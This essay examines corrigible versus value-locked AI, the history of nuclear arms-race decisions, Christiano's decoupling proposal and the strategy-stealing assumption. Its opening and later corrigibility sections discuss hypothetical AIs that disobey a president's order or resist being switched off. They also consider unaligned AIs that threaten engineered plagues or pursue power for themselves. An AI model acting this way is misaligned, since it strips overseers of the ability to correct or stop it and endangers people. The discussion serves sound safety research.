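An AI that pursued fixed values would be harder to redirect in this way. If it had a permanent goal of protecting the country, it would keep the missile defences running even if someone persuaded the president to order them shut down. In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Wei Dai argued that a corrigible AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the user's goals and pursues them directly. The difference would be greatest when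 others were ready to exploit those mistakes.

Dai's comparison assumes that the second AI has understood the goals correctly. If it hasn't, the president can't correct it, so a mistake in its values could be permanent. A rival could still deceive it about the facts, for instance by convincing it that the defences endangered the country.

Christiano answered that his kind of AI follows what its user would want on reflection, such as staying in control, rather than whatever the user says at the moment. Such an AI might refuse to switch off the defences because it predicts that the president would regret the order. This gives some protection against manipulation, but it moves the AI closer to one with fixed values. Another commenter, riceissa, replied that people often disagree with what they would think on reflection, so the present user would probably be unhappy with such an AI. Dai added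 that the AI might learn the wrong way to carry out the reflection. It would then disobey the president because it had wrongly predicted what she would want.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. An AI could follow orders in most matters but refuse to cross a few fixed limits, so that a rival who won over the overseer would control it only within those limits. The limits would be hard to correct, so it would make sense to set them only on matters where people are already confident.

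Roughly speaking, corrigibility is safer as long as a rival is less likely to manipulate the overseer into a disastrous order than the developers are to give the AI disastrously wrong values. This assumes that the two disasters are equally bad and that an overseer who hasn't been manipulated would catch the wrong values. Developers have little experience of giving AI values that will never need correcting, so the risk of wrong values is probably high at present. The balance could shift against corrigibility if better persuasion makes manipulation more likely or better alignment research makes wrong values less likely.

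An overseer has good reason to start with a corrigible AI, because the overseer can later order it to lock in its values, while an AI whose values are already locked in may not accept an order to become corrigible. But a rival would then have the most to gain from persuading the overseer just before that order is given, when the effect of a single success could become permanent.

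## Nuclear decisions made under race pressure

The arguments so far rest mostly on models, simulations and short experiments. The history of nuclear weapons is a longer record of what leaders do when they and their rivals hold powerful tools that obey orders. A bomb has no goals of its own and never resists its owner, so apart from accidents, the danger has come from the people in charge. Historians can compare what those people believed about their rivals with what the rivals were doing, although historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

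### Building the bomb, 1942–1945

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In October 1941 President Roosevelt approved the programme that became the Manhattan Project. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable effort, partly because it expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Allies did not find this out until late 1944.

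*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) argues that racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew. Germany had started early and had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter alerting Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

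Few people reconsidered when the German threat disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat describes asking to leave Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Security officers accused him of spying. Their evidence did not hold up, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

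Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory worked, and others because the bomb might save American lives in the war against Japan. Some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

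In 1941 the government science administrator Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy, which Ord considers a large mistake because politicians spent so little time on it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill refused. Ord believes Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think he mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Soviet spies were already sending home detailed reports, so openness would have given away less than the two leaders supposed.

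On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Within ten days, a group of scientists in Chicago answered with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

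The Franck Report argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would be unwise whether or not leaders expected an agreement to control the weapon. If an agreement was possible, the attack would destroy the trust it needed. If a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start and extend the American lead while other countries could only guess whether a bomb would work. The report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome that lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years after the report.

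The committee's panel of four physicists could not think of a demonstration that would make Japan surrender, but it recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used (Scientific Panel, 1945). In July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. A petition from the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues, which never reached Truman, asked him to give Japan a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms and to consider the danger of an arms race.

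Nobody could undo the bombings, which had killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima alone by the end of 1945, or hide from other governments that the bomb worked. But *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, an online essay, argues that without the project the bomb would still have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The American nuclear monopoly gave the American and Soviet governments four years to reach an agreement. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous atomic work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

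Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch made it harsher, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US keeps them until the last stage | The US destroys them within three months |
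| Punishment for cheating | Swift, possibly by atomic attack | Each country applies its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Does not cover atomic matters | Covers atomic matters |

Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have revealed their uranium and laboratories while the United States still had the bombs to destroy them. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

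Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for any of several reasons. In August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors. By mid-1946 American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. More time and better advice would probably not have solved these problems.

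American leaders also felt little urgency to bargain over the bomb because they underestimated the Soviet Union. Groves thought that the Soviets lacked both good uranium and the industry to process it. According to a joke in wartime Washington, they could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Americans had earlier hurried to build the bomb because they overestimated Germany.

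Several American generals favoured a preventive war while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to threaten one. The government didn't attack. The public was tired of war, and the country had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. This counts somewhat against Herd's fear that whoever has a temporary lead will strike, although a more decisive weapon might have been more tempting.

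### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952

The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. The US Atomic Energy Commission then had to advise Truman on whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. The commission warned in a memorandum, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that one such bomb could obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more.

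The commission turned to its General Advisory Committee of scientists, which met for two days in October 1949 and consulted diplomats, intelligence staff and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. In *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949), six of them, including the committee's chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon evil in any light. The committee had considered what would happen if the Soviets built one anyway, and thought that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

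Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead on 31 January 1950. His final meeting with the three senior officials who had studied the question lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his objections, but Truman cut him short. According to later accounts, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon and, when the officials said yes, replied that the United States had no choice. But in August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) stated that it was still impossible to say whether such a weapon was feasible.

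Truman could have cancelled the research at any time, but a successful test would show every government that a hydrogen bomb was possible. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who sat on a government disarmament panel, urged Secretary of State Acheson to postpone the first test and offer the Soviets an agreement that neither side would test one. The agreement would not have needed inspectors, because countries could detect such large explosions from abroad. Bush also objected that the test was due only days before a presidential election, so an outgoing president would be making the choice for his successor. The government carried out the test on 1 November. Bush later said that it had ruled out the only kind of agreement with the Soviets that he thought possible at the time.

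The physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisory committee had been basically right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, suggested in his memoirs that restraint would have achieved little, because Stalin's government would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account weakens the case that the Soviets would have agreed to a ban, but it does not refute the committee's argument that the United States could have defended itself without the weapon.

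### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American advisers warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets might have several hundred missiles as early as 1959 and thousands during the 1960s. A surprise attack with that many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off.

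Satellite photographs showed no such force existed. An official estimate in September 1961 put it at 10 to 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear war at the research organisation RAND, remembered the true figure as four, compared with about 40 American missiles. He had believed he was helping to prevent a catastrophe, but later thought that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem.

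American leaders had several years to think about the supposed missile gap, but they lacked reliable information, and secrecy prolonged the mistake. The Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's figures but had little influence. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, although the choice was in principle reversible, since a government can dismantle missiles. In October 1961 an American official publicly revealed that the United States was far ahead. This humiliated Khrushchev and may have encouraged him to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

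### Thirteen days and a few minutes

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. Many at first wanted an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he could lift and which gave Khrushchev time to respond. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

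Robert Kennedy, President John F. Kennedy's brother and adviser, later wrote that if the president and his advisers had been forced to decide within 24 hours during the Cuban missile crisis, they would have chosen a very different and much riskier course. The extra time helped the president find a cautious response, but even after thirteen days his advisers did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion.

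On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more. He had only minutes to think, and he decided that the warning was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because he did not trust the new system. The warning was indeed false, caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

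Petrov could not order a launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But a missile takes only about half an hour to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union, so the leaders would have had very little time to decide once his report reached them. They could not have recalled any missiles they launched in reply.

A country can reduce this pressure by putting some of its missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and would probably survive a first strike. Its leaders can then wait to see whether an attack is real and still retaliate if it is. Submarines reduce the loss from coming second, the quantity c in the earlier illustration.

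### Agreements that lasted

In October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. That August they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. As in Bush's proposal, each side could detect violations from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections.

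Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the treaty.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single authority with a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The record supports this, but such agreements can come late. The test ban came nearly 11 years after the first hydrogen bomb test and required the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986.

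### Did leaders lack time, or simply disagree?

One can read this history as a series of decisions that leaders made knowingly, after deliberating and hearing objections that failed to persuade them. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, notes that Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found Franck's recommendations unpersuasive. The debate over the hydrogen bomb lasted about three months, and Truman knew that his own scientific advisers opposed the bomb.

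This is at least partly true of 1945 and 1950, when officials had weeks or months to consider the main objections and another year might not have changed their minds. It is a poor description of the missile gap, in which leaders acted on false information, or of 1983, when there was hardly any time to deliberate.

Even the longer debates involved very few people. The public knew nothing of the atomic bomb until the United States had used it, and officials debated the hydrogen bomb mostly in secret. Most of the public debate therefore came after the decisions.

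Rivalry can also change the subject of a debate without shortening it. The advisory committee asked whether the United States would be better off in a world with hydrogen bombs, but by the end of the debate Truman was asking whether the Soviets could build one. Once he treated that as the deciding question, more time to think about what Americans wanted would have made little difference.

### How well the comparison fits AI

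Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is in some ways a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its course. It is therefore better evidence of how leaders think and make mistakes than of how an AI race will end.

False beliefs about rivals are the clearest similarity, and they arose over biological weapons too. After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat. They secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although the United States had ended its own. A government considering a sprint to build powerful AI would do well to find out first whether its rival is sprinting too.

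Detecting an advanced AI project could be harder than counting missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but an ordinary-looking data centre can house an advanced AI project. Large purchases of chips and electricity would provide some clues, but would not show what the AI was for.

Private companies also play a much larger part in AI. Governments paid for the early nuclear programmes and could have cancelled them. AI companies have customers and investors, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. But companies that sell AI also reveal some of what it can do, which makes it less likely that a belief in a rival's lead will rest entirely on rumour.

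Software is easier to copy than a bomb. Separating the right kind of uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Soviet spies saved their country an estimated one to two years, but it still had to build reactors and factories. A thief who copies a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it. Ord expects important AI secrets to leak within roughly two months to two years, so a leading developer could not safely leave work on safety until the end. For the same reason, an overseer should not count on a long lead to decide what it wants.

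The race for nuclear weapons has a natural stopping point, because once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so AI rivals may find it harder to decide that they have enough.

Finally, AI can advise its owner. An honest AI adviser could have put Szilard's arguments directly to Truman, or told Kennedy's advisers how little they knew about the Soviet troops in Cuba. It would have helped less with the missile gap, which ended because of better satellite photographs rather than better reasoning. A leader also remains free to ignore an obedient adviser, as Truman ignored eight scientists who all gave him the same advice.

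## Letting AI compete while people reflect

The officials who debated the hydrogen bomb had to work out what they wanted while keeping up with the Soviet Union. In 2021 Christiano proposed a way for overseers of aligned AI to separate these two tasks. He calls it decoupling, which means keeping the ongoing competition from affecting the outcome of reflection.

His reason is that competition changes the people in it. It rewards those who fight well, hand decisions to whichever AI is ready first, and take up ideas because they spread easily. People who reflect without that pressure can wait to delegate a decision until they trust an AI's judgment more than their own.

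### Delegating the competition

Christiano's example has two rivals, Alice and Bob. The proposal has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob each hand the competition to an aligned AI, which makes money for its owner and fights wars if necessary.
2. Each AI gathers flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use its owner can decide later. It also keeps its owner safe and shields them from the effects of the competition.
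3. Alice and Bob think, learn and settle their disagreements at their own pace.
4. Once they know better what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use what they have gathered.

Eventually the AI systems become so capable that Alice and Bob could contribute almost nothing to the competition themselves, so they lose nothing by staying out of it.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and Transcript of Talk on “Can Goodness Compete?”*, illustrates the idea with parents who hire a security guard for their children. The parents supply the values, and the guard supplies the labour. Carlsmith is confident that human labour will become hopelessly uncompetitive, but people's values could still shape the future if capable AI worked on people's behalf.

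Alice and Bob could instead pause the competition until they had finished reflecting. They would have to stop fighting and halt any economic development that could later give one of them an advantage. Christiano doesn't dismiss this goal, but thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people need a stopgap. A pause also requires everyone's agreement, whereas Alice can delegate to her AI regardless of what Bob does. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, a rival that stopped its AI for a year ended up with a ninth of the total. If that rival had rested while its AI kept working, it would still have had half.

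Even without AI, people can compete first and reflect later. But someone who has spent 20 years fighting may no longer want what they wanted at the start, so the competition still affects the result. Misaligned AI would make this much worse. If the best way to compete were to build AI that wanted power for itself, whatever goals that AI happened to have would determine the future.

Neither approach is politically neutral. A pause hurts whoever leads in AI or weapons, while decoupling hurts people who like the results of unrestrained competition, such as those who simply want something from Earth to spread through the universe.

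### The strategy-stealing assumption

Decoupling works only if an AI whose owner hasn't yet decided what they want can keep up with an AI that already has a definite goal. Christiano examined this condition in September 2019 as the "strategy-stealing assumption". The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long run, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy for gaining similar flexible influence.

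If the assumption is true, and humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources while unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent, humans can expect to decide how at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources are eventually used.

Influence needs to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can start planning for them now, but people need resources that will be useful whatever they decide, such as money or computing power. An aligned AI can easily match a rival's strategy for gathering these by making the same investments and putting the profits in its owner's account. Other kinds of influence are harder to match. For example, Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that help only one set of values.

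Gathering flexible influence can also involve irreversible choices. Carlsmith points out that the most competitive strategy might require suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An owner who later decided this was wrong could redirect the resources but not undo the harm.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) explains that in some two-player games the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy. The first player can do this without watching an opponent and copying them. Likewise, Christiano's aligned AI finds its own plans by the same methods that an unaligned AI would use.

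One critic compared relying on the assumption to being a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent, and realises too late that the opponent's strategy was to shoot first. The comparison slightly misrepresents the assumption, which requires only that both gunfighters could have chosen to shoot first. But the assumption does fail if one of them doesn't know he is in a duel, and the critic feared that kind of surprise from a small, hidden group with powerful AI.

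### The symmetry argument

Christiano took the argument for the 99 per cent from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed total. The argument applies to symmetric games, in which the rules treat every player alike.

Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition and know how the remaining player chooses, including any use of chance. Each of the 99 can choose in the same way, independently of the others. All 100 then play the same way under rules that treat them alike, so each expects a hundredth of the total and the coalition expects 99 per cent. More generally, Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total, where k is any whole number above 1.

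Smaller majorities may be guaranteed less than their proportional share. A coalition with 60 per cent of the players is guaranteed only half, because 60 per cent is more than 1/2 but less than 2/3. A game from the discussion of Taylor's result shows that this guarantee can't be improved. Five players each put one coin in a pot and pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the pot. Two of the players are partners and pick different colours. If the other three all pick blue, the partner who picked red wins the whole pot. If the three split two to one, one of them shares the pot equally with one of the partners. So the three players can't win more than half the pot, even though they put in 60 per cent of the coins.

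Coalitions without a majority get no useful guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, players pick from a long list of options, and those who made the most popular choice split everything. A majority can secretly agree on a random option and take nearly everything. This is a problem for rival overseers. Christiano's example counts all humans as one side, but a single company or state will probably hold much less than half of the world's resources. An overseer with 20 per cent could lose nearly all of its share if the others combined against it.

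Taylor also notes that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so an AI can't just repeat the moves of a rival in a different position. It would have to copy how the rival chooses a plan to suit its circumstances, and Taylor leaves open how it could do this.

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to use as a starting point while looking for ways it could fail. One reviewer thought his essay made a better case that the assumption was mostly false.

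### Eleven ways the assumption can fail

Christiano lists these possible failures:

1. **AI alignment:** people may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI.
2. **Value drift over generations:** later generations may want different things from the people who planned for them.
3. **Other alignment problems:** institutions may pursue their own agendas, such as improving short-term statistics.
4. **Human fragility:** people need to stay alive, which gives others a way to threaten them.
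5. **Persuasion as fragility:** a rival can redirect an AI by changing its owner's mind.
6. **Asymmetric persuasion:** some values are easier to spread than others.
7. **Value-sensitive bargaining:** a minority may get half of everything by threatening to destroy the world.
8. **Recklessness:** those who don't mind a disaster can use riskier strategies.
9. **Short-term unity and coordination:** agents with simple, explicit values may find it easier to work together.
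10. **Simulations:** civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, which could change the best strategy in strange ways.
11. **Other preferences:** people also spend resources on things besides long-term influence.

If every overseer had corrigible AI, the first problem would be largely solved, but many of the other problems could still give one overseer an advantage over another.

Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from races that leave everyone worse off. In such a race, all the participants would welcome a reliable agreement to slow down. When strategy-stealing fails, somebody benefits and may have no reason to agree. His extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't match this strategy without giving that up.

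Carlsmith also suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards. This is the main threat to decoupling, because owners would then still lose by stopping to think. He believes the best futures would require people to prevent some kinds of competition, despite the risk that those with the power to prevent it would become tyrants.

### Fragile owners and reckless rivals

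An aligned AI has to keep its owner alive, partly because the owner wants to live and partly because the owner hasn't yet given it final instructions. An AI that cares only about paperclips doesn't need to keep people alive, so it could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems they depend on. Christiano notes that people could also have an advantage, because they can attack the complicated infrastructure that AI relies on.

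Christiano traces the problem to how an aligned AI defines its goal. "Do what this person wants" is a simple instruction as long as the person is there to ask. If they die, the AI has to work out what they would have wanted. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage and have their AI revive them when the danger has passed. He thinks this would work, but that most people would hate it and it almost certainly won't be necessary.

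Two human overseers are both fragile, so neither has the paperclip maker's advantage. But one may have more to lose by dying. If Bob has finished reflecting and given his AI complete instructions, it can carry them out after his death, but Alice's AI can't do the same if she is still undecided. The threat of assassination therefore gives her a reason to make up her mind early, even though her AI is competing well.

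Those who care less about whether the world survives gain an advantage from being reckless. They can use a productive but dangerous technology that others avoid. They can also make threats or promises that help in negotiations but might destroy part of what everyone is competing for.

Christiano doesn't consider this a big problem, because it is much easier to cause human extinction deliberately than by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he doesn't think the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on technology and that he could be wrong. When Dai points out that somebody might build an AI to kill everyone in order to end suffering, Christiano agrees that those who want a barren universe have an advantage.

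A commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that small groups also have less reason to help prevent a shared disaster. Suppose a dangerous technology adds one percentage point to its user's share of the world's resources but has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. A group with 1 per cent that uses it would end up with 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per cent on average, so it gains. A group with 50 per cent would end up with 0.9 × 51 = 45.9 per cent on average, so it loses. With these invented numbers, any group with less than 9 per cent gains on average by using the technology.

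The calculation treats death as no worse than losing one's resources, so it exaggerates how many people would gamble. But even a small group that isn't indifferent to disaster could understand the danger, hear an honest warning from its AI and still order the AI to go ahead. Larger groups can't safely copy this strategy, so they would have to stop the small one.

### Can a corrigible AI compete for an undecided owner?

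An owner who leaves to reflect still has to give the AI some instructions. In his 2019 exchange with Christiano, Dai argued that respecting an owner's short-term preferences conflicts with competing well. He compared an owner who doesn't understand which resources matter to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player knows that the opponent is gaining better positions but can't do anything about it except hand every decision to another AI that plays only to win.

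Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than an order such as "start a car company". An AI could use everything it knows to carry out that request. If the owner thought rivals were gathering resources that would be more useful, the owner would think the AI did better by pursuing those resources too.

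Dai thought this was much broader than what Christiano had described before. One of Christiano's earlier essays, for example, discussed an AI that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that his AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only a step in training, and that the finished AI would learn from something much smarter.

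His broad reading fits his view that the AI should follow what its owner would want on reflection. He argued that even an owner's wish to stay in control has to be understood this way, because owners may not be able to tell whether they control a very capable AI.

This reply helps to explain how the AI could compete, but makes it less clear that the AI would meet the conditions of Soares and colleagues, since it might resist an owner who tried to switch it off. When Dai raised this, Christiano said that corrigibility and satisfying preferences on reflection were different. Whether his kind of AI was corrigible would depend on what its owner wanted on reflection, and he accepted that the owner might not want a corrigible AI. He thought developers might still want to make AI corrigible in every case as a safeguard.

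The safeguard would make the AI corrigible in the 2015 sense, but some of Dai's objection would apply again, because an owner who can always stop the AI can stop it at the wrong moment. How much this matters depends on how often the owner interferes. Owners who are busy reflecting might lose very little, but they would also notice fewer of the AI's mistakes. Nervous owners who approved every decision would soon be in the same position as Dai's chess player.

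Loyalty is a further disadvantage if the competition lasts through many generations of AI. An AI that must eventually hand everything back to its owner has to make sure that each successor will do so too. Rivals indifferent to their successors' values can skip this work and expand faster. Partly for this reason, one critic of decoupling thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that competition would go on shaping values indefinitely. If so, a scheme that requires AI to stay loyal through huge changes could fall behind, however well its first AI is aligned.

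### When the AI has to come back and ask

Another objection is that owners might not be able to stay out of the competition for long. A commenter on the 2021 proposal argued that in a strange enough situation, there may be no fact about what the owner intends. If the owner has never thought about it and the AI can't confidently infer an answer, the AI must ask, and the owner has to reflect on a problem that the competition has produced.

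Competition tends to create such situations. Rivals look for moves that their opponents haven't imagined, and new technology raises questions that nobody had reason to ask before. A rival might offer Alice's AI a valuable alliance on condition that it treats copies of human minds as citizens. If Alice hasn't decided whether such copies are people, her AI can't tell whether the deal serves her. The commenter expected owners to be overwhelmed quickly unless something put fairly strong limits on the competition.

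A low rate of difficult questions wouldn't necessarily protect owners. Suppose only one decision in 100,000 needs the owner's judgment. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a day will ask about one question every three months, but one that makes a million will ask ten a day.

Alice could give her AI a default, such as refusing any deal that raises an unanswered moral question and can't be reversed. This would protect her time to think, but rivals with fewer scruples could accept the deals her AI refused. Christiano's suggestion that AI learn its owner's views during training would help with questions that come up often. Neither measure completely separates reflection from competition, but both seem likely to reduce interruptions, which might still give Alice years of useful thought.

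### Competition as a check on bad thinking

If decoupling worked perfectly, how people reflected would have no effect on the resources they ended up with. Christiano finds this somewhat frightening, because competition now removes some bad ideas. He describes three people whom perfect decoupling would protect:

- Alice doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it seriously.
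- Bob belongs to a community with such bad habits of thought that it keeps making factual mistakes and reaches insane conclusions about what to do.
- Charlie is careless, and if he reflects for long enough he will eventually build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad.

Normally all three would lose influence to more careful or capable people. With decoupling, they could keep their full share and use it on projects that nobody really likes.

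Dai thinks the problem may be much larger, because perhaps hardly anyone knows how to think well without competitive pressure. He argues that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest and through other societies adopting them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift. People partly choose their beliefs to show loyalty or intelligence, so beliefs can change for reasons that have little to do with truth. New technology such as social media can also damage public debate without anyone intending it.

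Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for widespread, permanent decline of this kind. He had in mind a world with secure property and a high quality of life, while many of the worst cases seem to depend on violence and insecure property. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but said he was watching a severe decline happen. He mentioned acquaintances who had become certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen, and local political debates in which people judged arguments by the speaker's race or sex.

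The two also gave rough estimates of how much of the future's potential value people would lose by reflecting badly. Dai thought it was probably well over half. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent from harder ones. Competition might prevent about half of the avoidable mistakes and few of the harder ones, so on his figures it would save roughly 5 per cent of the total value. These guesses show why he still favours decoupling, though the case for it would be much weaker if Dai were right.

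This is hard to settle from history, because societies have never had a long period of reflection without competition. Competition also tests factual beliefs better than it tests values. An army with bad maps tends to lose, but a cruel army with good maps may win. Under decoupling, the AI systems would still be competing, so Bob's AI would need accurate beliefs about the world even if Bob didn't have them. He could ask it to correct his factual mistakes, though he might refuse to listen. The competition wouldn't test his conclusions about what is worth wanting.

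Christiano suggests that careful people could impose some of this discipline on themselves. They could look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, and ask whether they still endorsed those choices. He doubts that most people are careful enough for this to work. Societies could also keep safe forms of competition, for instance by letting states compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. They could also restrict what people may do with their resources until those people show reasonable competence. Somebody would have to judge that competence, and rivals would obviously have an interest in who the judge was.

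Christiano's main concern about the avoidable mistakes is that people will lock in a bad view before they have a chance to change their minds. He would most like to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. Such a restriction would give Bob's community more time to recover from its mistakes, but wouldn't ensure that the community recovered.

### How long people would have

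Christiano began to doubt his estimate of ten years to a generation for reflection when a commenter pointed out that biological humans would reflect much more slowly than minds running at computer speed. Someone could start settling space before the humans had finished. Christiano agreed that human reflection was slow, and said he didn't know whether people would delay settlement long enough for it to be relevant.

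Ten years, his lower figure, would be short for the kind of reflection he hopes for. He thinks the moral change people know and trust best involves talking, gradually improving their norms, and raising one generation after another, and raising just one generation takes about twenty years. He wants people to change human nature slowly, even if technology allows them to go faster.

AI could save time by predicting what people would conclude after reflection. Christiano expects people to rely on such predictions eventually, but not until everyone is ready, many years after it first becomes possible. If competition leaves only a few years, overseers may have to either rely on the predictions before they trust them or act on views they haven't finished working out.

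## How AI could help rivals reach a bargain

Overseers who hand the competition to AI may gain time to think, but the competition could still destroy much of what they are competing for. They could avoid that loss by agreeing on how to divide what is at stake. States in dispute have the same option, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fight anyway. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on the outcome they expect from fighting.

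### Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 between them or go to war over it. War costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. It is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Whatever the odds of winning, there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to war, as long as they agree on the odds, neither enjoys gambling, and they can divide the prize finely.

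Fearon considers three reasons why rational leaders might still miss the deal. One is that leaders have private information about their own strength and determination. If each side is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but bluffing can bring a better deal, so neither believes the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, perhaps partly because Japan kept its strength secret.

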